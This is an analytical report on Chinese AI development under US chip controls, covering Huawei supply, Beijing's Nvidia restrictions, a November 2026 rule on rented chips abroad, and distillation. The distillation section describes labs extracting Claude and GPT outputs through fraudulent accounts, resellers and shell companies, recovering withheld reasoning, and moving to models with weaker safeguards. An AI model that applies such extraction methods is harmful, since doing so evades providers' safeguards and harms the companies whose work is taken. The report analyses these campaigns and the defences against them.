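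On 26 November 2026 the New York Times reportedly put the total computing power Nvidia makes at more than 25 times Huawei's. That is close to a forecast by McGuire, a former US official, in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire expected Huawei to produce 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In this forecast, Huawei makes more chips each year but falls further behind because Nvidia's output grows faster and its chips improve more.

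These ratios exaggerate China's disadvantage because they leave out its other chipmakers, including Baidu, Alibaba, Cambricon and Moore Threads, and the Nvidia chips that its labs still own or rent. They also understate it because they treat every unit of computing power as equal, although 50,000 slower chips are harder to use for one training run than a few thousand fast ones.

In September 2025, Huawei announced that the Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950 intended partly for training, would arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026. DeepSeek's founder reportedly gave investors the same date for Huawei's training chips. The Ascend 960, which Huawei said would have about twice the 950's computing power and memory, should follow in the fourth quarter of 2027. These announcements don't guarantee a large supply, and Huawei has to make both generations without the best foreign equipment.

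Even a model trained on Chinese chips may depend on foreign parts. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart samples of the 910C and found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and without it an AI chip would be idle most of the time because data would arrive too slowly. If Meituan's cluster used similar 910Cs, some parts of the chips that trained LongCat-2.0 came from companies that must follow US export rules.

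US rules have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and TSMC is not allowed to make advanced AI processors for Huawei, so Huawei cannot count on getting more of either. It can turn to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but SMIC depends on older lithography machines from ASML. Huawei says it has developed its own high-bandwidth memory for the 950 series. If its partners can make this memory in large quantities, one of the main limits on Ascend production will ease, but memory factories also need foreign tools. A lab that buys Ascend chips therefore still depends on foreign suppliers indirectly, through the companies that make the chips and memory. The lab has more time to respond to new restrictions because Washington cannot disable chips it already has, but a loss of tools or spare parts would eventually reduce the supply of new ones.

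### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

The Chinese government limits companies' choice between Nvidia and Huawei chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them.

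In 2026 Beijing held back most of the H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. About 600,000 were in Hong Kong in early November, as many as the 910Cs that Huawei had planned to make in the whole year. Because an H200 is faster than a 910C, Beijing was keeping at least as much computing power out of the country as Huawei's leading chip was due to add.

This policy makes sense if officials care more about the long-term growth of Chinese chipmaking than about the labs' next models. Chinese chipmakers need customers to pay for new designs and find faults in their software, and companies that can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to help. The reported plan to allow limited numbers of H200s for training while steering inference to Chinese chips would give Huawei customers for the work its chips can already do. It would hold the labs back less than a complete ban, though they would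 still have fewer chips than they want.

### Whether US controls helped Huawei

Critics of the US controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, say the controls gave Huawei a protected market. There is good evidence for this. Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before 2023 and has since lost a large share of it to Chinese chipmakers. Meituan started adapting its software to Chinese chips in 2023, the year after the first controls, partly to secure its chip supply, according to ifeng. Meituan might not have spent three years on this work if it could have relied on buying Nvidia's best chips.

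But Beijing, as well as Washington, was protecting Huawei. Beijing has wanted its own chip industry since long before the US controls, and its treatment of Nvidia's H200 shows that it will restrict purchases even when Washington allows them. Lifting the controls would probably not restore Nvidia's old market share. It might give Chinese labs many more chips for training, if Beijing allowed the imports, while leaving Huawei with a large protected market for inference.

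Supporters of the controls point to the shortage of compute, for which the evidence is at least as strong. DeepSeek could not serve V4-Pro to as many customers as it wanted. On 6 December 2026 MiniMax, whose previous model carries traces of Blackwell chips, said that compute had been the main limit on its M4 model. Companies have also paid three times the previous year's price for an H200 server, which they would not do if they had a ready supply of good chips.

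The two accounts describe effects on different timescales. The controls have made Chinese labs slower and more constrained now, but will probably make Chinese chips better by 2030 than they would otherwise have been. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether Huawei can get enough memory and advanced processors. Its customers have shown that they can write the software, so the controls on chipmaking tools and memory may matter more in the long run than the rules on which Nvidia chips China can buy.

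## Training on the answers of Claude and GPT

A Chinese lab that cannot get enough chips can still benefit indirectly from American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for the compute that trained GPT and Claude, and a lab that collects enough of these models' answers can train its own model to imitate them. Since February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have accused at least eight Chinese companies of doing this without permission. If the labs depend heavily on this, American companies could set them back by guarding their own products better, even without export controls.

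### How a student learns from a teacher

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher answers a large number of questions, and the student trains on the questions and answers as if people had written them. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Training then raises the probability of the token that the teacher wrote. If *q(x)* is the student's probability for that token, training tries to reduce this quantity:

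*loss from text* = −log *q(x)*

A lab that has the teacher's weights can use more information. Before choosing a token, the teacher computes a probability *p(v)* for every entry *v* in the vocabulary, and the student can learn to match all of them:

*loss from full probabilities* = −Σ *p(v)* log *q(v)*, summed over the vocabulary

Suppose a sentence begins "Share prices", and the teacher gives a probability of 60 per cent to "fell", 30 per cent to "dropped" and 10 per cent to "declined". A student trained on the full probabilities gets all three numbers at once, while a student trained on text gets only one word. The two losses are equal on average, so the student trained on text eventually learns the same thing, but it needs far more examples. To estimate the 10 per cent to within about one percentage point, it would need about 900 samples of the same sentence. In practice, the student makes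 up for this by learning from many similar sentences.

DeepSeek could use full probabilities when it distilled V4 from its own specialist models. Customers of Claude or GPT mostly get text, and Anthropic and OpenAI withhold or summarise much of the reasoning that comes before an answer. A student model that sees only the final answer to a mathematics problem learns little about how to reach it. This explains why several Chinese labs, in Anthropic's account, went to great trouble to recover the reasoning as well.

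A lab can also use a rival's model in training without having its own model copy the rival's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai had Claude write tasks and filter training data, and that Alibaba used it to help build practice environments. In these cases the lab's model learns from its own attempts, and judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so Claude's ability limits the model less than it would if the model copied Claude's answers.

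Frontier labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about distilling another company's models without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it calls distillation illicit when a lab copies a model's abilities covertly, on an industrial scale and without authorisation.

However, breaking a supplier's terms is not obviously theft, and Fortune (2026) described a disagreement over where standard industry practice ends. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* found some irony in the complaint, since both companies trained their own models on vast amounts of text without the writers' consent.

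### The accusations

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to gain access to those models. The same month, Google reported that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, but Google blamed companies and researchers in general.

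Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. On 23 February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's response. In a June letter to US lawmakers, it accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). Anthropic published much larger counts in September. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days it covers.

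| Lab | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
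| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they cannot be added. Anthropic first reported at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in September. If those all took place after 5 June, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million a day, below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reported. That would mean Alibaba increased its use of Claude after Anthropic complained to lawmakers. But some of the exchanges may be earlier traffic that Anthropic had missed.

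Because Anthropic blocks customers in China, the labs went through intermediaries. Resellers known as "transfer stations" hold many accounts under other names and pass on requests from people who cannot open their own. Some also save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime trained on conversations bought this way, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

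Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sometimes sent their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests and kept some of the answers for training. One request came from a user who was analysing surveillance camera footage and who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military. DeepSeek allegedly relayed requests that contained live passwords for a Russian government database. If these accounts are accurate, two labs that many people choose as an alternative to American AI were passing sensitive Chinese and Russian data to an American company.

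OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). OpenAI said it had disrupted a coordinated campaign to extract its models' reasoning and linked the main cluster of activity to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming the company.

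### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three labs based on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax case is probably the strongest, because Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

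However, Anthropic has not published the records behind these conclusions. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the labs it accuses and has long supported export controls on China. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, a Washington think tank that is itself worried about distillation, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic needs less inference to count the exchanges than to determine who ordered them and what the answers were for.

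On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They went further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

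Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after R1. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions. But that would not explain why the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the period they give.

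The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, and for part of that time Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone. Moonshot could have added some Fable answers late in post-training, but it had little time to do more. Anthropic did not mention Fable in its September account of Moonshot's campaign. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. The agencies may have classified evidence that would settle these questions, but the public version does not establish that distillation is the core of any lab's work.

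The accused companies seem to have said little in public. Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about distillation in November. DeepSeek had earlier acknowledged possible indirect copying through web pages in V3's training data. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled K3, and that some pointed to its technical innovations. Anthropic made its more detailed allegations against Moonshot two months later, so those researchers were not responding to them.

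### How much text the labs could have collected

Anthropic has not said how long the exchanges were. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter would total 144 billion tokens, or 0.45 per cent of the roughly 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. The true average could be quite different, since a short question might take 1,000 tokens and a step in a long programming task 20,000 or more.

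| Exchanges | Share of 32 trillion tokens at 1,000 per exchange | At 5,000 | At 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, February: 13 million | 0.04 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Alibaba, June: 28.8 million | 0.09 per cent | 0.45 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| Alibaba, September: 151 million | 0.5 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 9.4 per cent |

Under most of these assumptions, Claude's answers would be a very small part of the student model's training data. The labs therefore still had to do nearly all of their own pretraining, with their own data and chips. Distillation cannot explain how DeepSeek or Alibaba learned to run a training job on thousands of processors.

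The amount of data used in post-training is the better measure of how much the answers matter, because labs would use most of them there, and post-training needs far less data than pretraining. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" describes about 1.5 million examples for the stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. For R1, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples at the equivalent stage. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would be 36 times the number used for R1.

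Not every exchange became a training example, though. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. A lab would also throw away answers that were wrong, repetitive or too easy. Even if Alibaba kept only one exchange in 36, it would have had as many examples as DeepSeek used for R1.

At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, 144 billion tokens would cost $3.6 million, and Alibaba's later total of 755 billion would cost about $19 million. Renting the chips for V4-Pro's training run might cost somewhat less, at $12 million. Still, $19 million is very cheap for a company of Alibaba's size, considering that Anthropic paid for the research and training behind the answers.

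The three agencies also call the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At the same price, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 220 billion tokens, or 45 million exchanges of 5,000 tokens, to double that figure. Nobody has alleged distillation on anything close to that scale for V3. The agencies' criticism is stronger if they mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to develop the same abilities alone.

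### What a student can learn this way

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other on 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. The first copy scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the second scored 72.6. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 55.0 and 62.1. Training on examples from a stronger model worked better than reinforcement learning and took much less computation.

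DeepSeek owned R1, so this distillation was authorised, but the result should hold whoever owns the teacher. It shows that fewer than a million good examples can transfer much of a model's reasoning ability. The student, however, was about a twentieth of the teacher's size and started far weaker. Labs like DeepSeek and Moonshot now have their own large models, only months behind Claude, so they have less left to copy. DeepSeek concluded that surpassing the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

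A better test would be to train the same near-frontier model twice, once with a rival's answers and once without, and compare the results. There seems to be no published study of this kind. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can significantly improve a model's programming, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has not released the data. It also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even from answers that have little to do with those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over.

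The leading Chinese labs arguably no longer gain much capability from distilling US models. DeepSeek, for instance, used its own models as V4's teachers and improved V4.1-Flash mainly with more practice tasks. Training on another developer's answers helps less when a model learns mostly by attempting tasks and checking the results.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because labs also use Claude to write tasks and grade attempts. A lab could truthfully say that its model learned by reinforcement learning even if an American model had written many of the tasks. The labs' behaviour also counts against the argument. In February Anthropic attributed a total of 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and by July it was counting more than five times that many each day. DeepSeek probably would not have gone to this trouble, or risked its customers' trust by relaying their requests, if the answers did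 nothing for its models. But the answers may not be essential, since at these prices even a small improvement would be worth buying.

Benchmark trends can't separate what the Chinese labs gained by distillation from what they gained by their own engineering, as SCSP rightly cautions. SCSP describes an Epoch AI index that combines results from more than 50 tests. On that index, the best Chinese model was about 3 points behind the best American one in January 2025 and about 9 points behind that November. A later comparison put Kimi K3 5 points behind Fable 5. The gap was smallest before the largest known distillation campaigns, then widened, then narrowed somewhat as the campaigns grew.

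### What happened when access became harder

Better evidence comes from how the labs fared when the American companies tightened their defences. Anthropic strengthened its systems for detecting distillation when it launched Fable 5, and it now asks some suspicious customers to prove their identity. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training. OpenAI has also introduced stricter safeguards.

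On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported that these measures were slowing Chinese labs. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date, according to the report, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the safeguards were partly responsible. Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new US rule on rented chips could now push the release into 2027.

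The report is credible, but it relies on anonymous sources, and the model's size could also explain a delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's previous releases, and models that large often run late. Three days before the report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says can match ones with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. So the safeguards may have delayed Z.ai's most important model, but they did not stop the company's work.

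*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a source who said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work, and that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's latest models instead. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which its staff thought had weaker protection. One company's defences can therefore lead Chinese labs to distil from its competitors' models. Cutting the labs off would require every American company with a strong model to protect it about equally well.

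The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in October DeepSeek's researchers estimated they were roughly three to six months behind the best American models, and thought the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. This is a second-hand account of an internal estimate, and it doesn't explain how they measured the gap. Still, DeepSeek's own staff should know better than anyone how they use American models' answers, and they had little reason to exaggerate the danger to one another.

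If the estimate is about right, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. That is valuable when labs release new models every few months, but DeepSeek would still be a strong lab without it. Distillation saves time because a rival can start collecting answers that show a better Claude's new abilities as soon as it comes out, instead of working out how to produce those abilities by trial and error. Because the rival has to wait for that release, distillation helps it stay close behind the American lab much more than it helps it take the lead.

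A complete cut-off is also unlikely. Labs would keep the answers they already have, and they could still download American open-weight models and use their full output probabilities. Nine months is therefore probably near the upper end of the delay DeepSeek would face from losing distillation alone. The delay could be longer if it also lost access to chips.

### The response in Washington

In an April 2026 memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign to distil American models through tens of thousands of accounts. A bill on distillation advanced in the House of Representatives the same month. In its June letter about Alibaba, Anthropic warned that the campaign turned hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical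 competitors", according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

The US government's existing powers are poorly suited to stopping unauthorised distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, points out that current export controls do not cover it. Z.ai allegedly used Claude on a large scale in June and July 2026 despite being on the Entity List. An American company can close accounts and complain that its terms were broken, but it would struggle to enforce a US judgment against a lab whose staff and property are in China.

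In the September advisory, the three agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the collected text is less useful. Altering answers could work well against a lab that cannot check millions of them. It could also harm honest customers wrongly identified as distillers, who would receive worse answers without knowing why.

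*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Martindale also thinks that direct distillation campaigns may be fairly simple to stop, but that the trade in other people's conversations will be much harder to stop. A lab that buys such records never has to contact Anthropic or OpenAI, so neither company has an account to close.

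## The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could force many foreign data centres to stop renting chips to Chinese labs. It tests the labs' dependence more directly than the H20 episode of 2025, when they still had chips bought earlier. By early December the test had only just begun, and data centres that already had Chinese customers had until February to get a licence.

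### Renting chips across a border

A data-centre company in Malaysia, for example, buys servers with Nvidia chips. A lab in Beijing rents a cluster of them for some months, sends its software and training text over the internet, runs the training from its own offices, and downloads the finished model. The files are small compared with the amount of calculation. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens take up roughly 130 terabytes at four bytes each, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in a little over a day.

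US export controls applied to the sale of the chips to Malaysia, but not to their use from Beijing. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was because the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and had taken the same position in 2014.

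For a time, Chinese companies could also get their own chips outside China, because the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. About a year later, the department announced that it would require licences for advanced chips going to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Data centres could keep using the chips they had, and Chinese labs could still rent chips from foreign owners.

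Moonshot seems to have relied heavily on such rentals. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios linked Moonshot to chips in Thailand, which were GB300s according to *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (China Money Network, 2026). That fits the trace in K3's weights. By late July the company wanted more Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a much larger model, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). In early November it was reportedly looking for them at European cloud companies, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026).

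ByteDance's plans are much larger. About 36,000 Blackwell chips are reportedly meant for its use in Malaysia. They would cost about $2.5 billion at DePue's estimated price and could handle more than a dozen training runs the size of V4-Pro's at once. According to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that Alibaba has also used Nvidia chips in Malaysia, run by a company called Speedmatrix at a data centre in the southern state of Johor.

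### Who needs a licence

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets two licence requirements. One depends on who uses a data centre, and the other on which country the chips go to.

Under the user requirement, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to a company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, and the requirement applies wherever the data centre is. Officials will review applications case by case, so some Chinese rentals could continue under licence.

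A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. A start-up that moved its top holding company abroad, as Manus did, might not count as Chinese, although data centres must also check for Chinese owners further up the ownership chain. Such a move would still be risky, given how Beijing treated Manus.

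"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across the chips. A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on:

- An H100 scores about 989 × 16 = 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 chips.
- A B200 scores about 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, so the limit is roughly 330 chips.
- A GB200 scores about 2,500 × 16 = 40,000, so the limit is 300 chips, or about four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

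A lab could still train a model on a cluster just under the limit, but it would take much longer. If the chips ran at 35 per cent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek would need about five months to train V3 and 14 months to train V4-Pro. A model as large as xAI's Grok 4 would take 60 years. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half. Labs could therefore use such a cluster for experiments, small models and a good deal of inference, but could hardly train a competitive frontier model on it.

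Renting 300 chips at each of ten sites would not solve this problem. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to "linked data centers" as a group, meaning sites that share work over a network. A lab could use ten separate sites to answer users' questions, but it could not train one model across them without constantly exchanging data between them, which would probably make them linked. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive.

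The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people. This helps ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the world's largest. The exemption could also make the rule harder to enforce, since a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". That threat should work best on operators that expect to buy more American chips, since an operator with a full building and no plans to expand has less to lose.

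The country requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than most countries to pass chips on to unauthorised buyers. Anyone sending advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them within one, now needs a licence, even if no Chinese company will use them. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in Johor can therefore add chips without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

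### Effects so far

The early reports mix things that companies have done with things they expect, and some of the delays began before the rule.

| Company | What it has reportedly done or expects | Connection to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia | Direct; it followed the announcement within days |
| Moonshot | Expects 12 months or more between major models, instead of six | A forecast that assumes it loses all foreign compute |
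| Tencent | Delayed its next model and expects slower development | Unclear; the causes probably came earlier |
| Alibaba | Expects slower cloud growth until 2028 | A forecast; the rule may be one of several causes |
| Z.ai | Missed its November date for GLM-5.5 | The delay came first; the rule could prolong it |
| Asian data centres | Approached US clients to replace Chinese ones | Direct |

The cancelled Indonesian deal is the rule's clearest effect. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* dates the cancellation to the week the rule was announced. The size of the cluster is uncertain, but market prices give a rough idea. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in November, according to an index reported by The Business Times. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, close to DePue's best estimate of the number that trained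 Kimi K3. A large customer would normally pay less per hour, so the cluster could have been bigger, or the contract longer.

Reuters reported Moonshot's forecast, citing people familiar with the matter. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so K4 would arrive in January 2027 after a six-month interval or in July 2027 after a 12-month one. A lab's latest model is on average three months old if the lab releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12. Moving to the longer interval would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag behind the leading American labs, even if each new model were as close to them at release as before. The gap at release would probably grow too, because a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

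Still, the forecast describes a bad case, because Moonshot could keep renting clusters below the limit and apply for a licence for larger ones. It was also short of chips well before November. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after K3's release because it lacked the compute to serve them.

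The evidence on Tencent and Alibaba comes from EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg broadcast about US chip curbs in general. The rule can't explain much of Tencent's delay, because a model that Tencent hoped to release soon would already have been in development for months, and no existing data centre has yet reached the licensing deadline. A more likely cause is the wider shortage of good chips, which Beijing has worsened by holding back H200s. Alibaba's forecast runs to 2028, so the loss of rented chips could play a larger part in it, though a cloud business can slow down for many other reasons.

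Nvidia has also reportedly halted its sales to China, which affects imported chips, while the rule affects chips that stay abroad. Because Beijing was already keeping most H200s out, the halt probably matters less to the labs' next models than losing access to rented Blackwell chips. But a lab that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia cannot count on buying them from Nvidia instead.

The early damage to data-centre owners looks modest. The index for B300 rents stood at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and fell 7 per cent within a few weeks. Rents would surely have fallen much further if Chinese labs had been the only customers for these chips. But the index may not reflect conditions in Johor, where operators built expecting Chinese demand. Wong (2026), in *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, is much gloomier about the region's prospects.

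### Whether officials can enforce it

Customs officers can find smuggled servers, but rented chips never move, so enforcement depends on the data centre finding out who is using them. The rule covers indirect access, so renting through a reseller does not make a large Chinese project legal, but the reseller can hide the user's identity, which might make the project hard to detect. Chinese labs allegedly used resellers and a shell company to get access to Claude, and they could try the same with chips.

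Hiding a cluster would probably be harder than hiding a Claude account. Anthropic had to pick out thousands of small accounts among its honest customers, whereas a frontier training run needs a few thousand chips in one place for months. Few companies can supply that, and the customer's bill would run to tens of millions of dollars. A new firm in Singapore that wanted 2,500 GB200s would stand out to any operator that checked its customers.

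Some operators may prefer not to check. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the US government's account. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American and Singaporean officers inspected the company's sites. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. A photograph with Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) shows a large Megaspeed data centre under construction in Malaysia on 22 October, more than a year after Nvidia stopped supplying the company.

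The rule could also increase smuggling, because the servers of an owner that loses its Chinese tenants would sell for far more inside China. According to customs data reported by EconoTimes, Malaysia's server exports to China rose by several billion dollars after the United States barred direct chip exports. Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, though smugglers may just have become better at hiding it since then.

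Moonshot may already have a deal to rent chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained documents describing a deal for the company to rent 32 B300 servers there. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine and each server has the usual eight chips, the deal covers 256 chips, about a tenth of what DePue thinks K3 needed. These chips could help Moonshot run its models and test ideas, but the company would need many more such deals to replace the Indonesian cluster.

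### What the host countries want

Malaysia and its neighbours have profited from Chinese demand for their data centres. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand at existing and planned data centres, with Malaysia hit hardest (박 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). A government facing such losses might be tempted to let operators ignore the rule. The bureau has tried to prevent this by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

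So far the governments have been cautious. Singapore said it was studying the details. A few days before the rule, Malaysia had announced that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips. The governments have good reason to cooperate, because a data centre without Nvidia's next generation of chips will lose customers of every nationality. They will cooperate more reliably if American companies take the space that Chinese ones leave. If the buildings stand empty, Malaysian officials will have a much stronger reason to ask for licences or to overlook a Chinese tenant.

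China can put pressure on both these governments and Washington. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that Beijing might respond by restricting rare earths, metals whose processing China dominates, or by sanctioning companies that rely on Chinese suppliers.

### Politics in Washington

Washington might also weaken the rule. The bureau issued it as an interim rule and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Even without changing the text, officials could approve licences generously. The AI Diffusion Rule is a discouraging precedent for supporters of tough controls, because the government never enforced it and has now formally withdrawn it.

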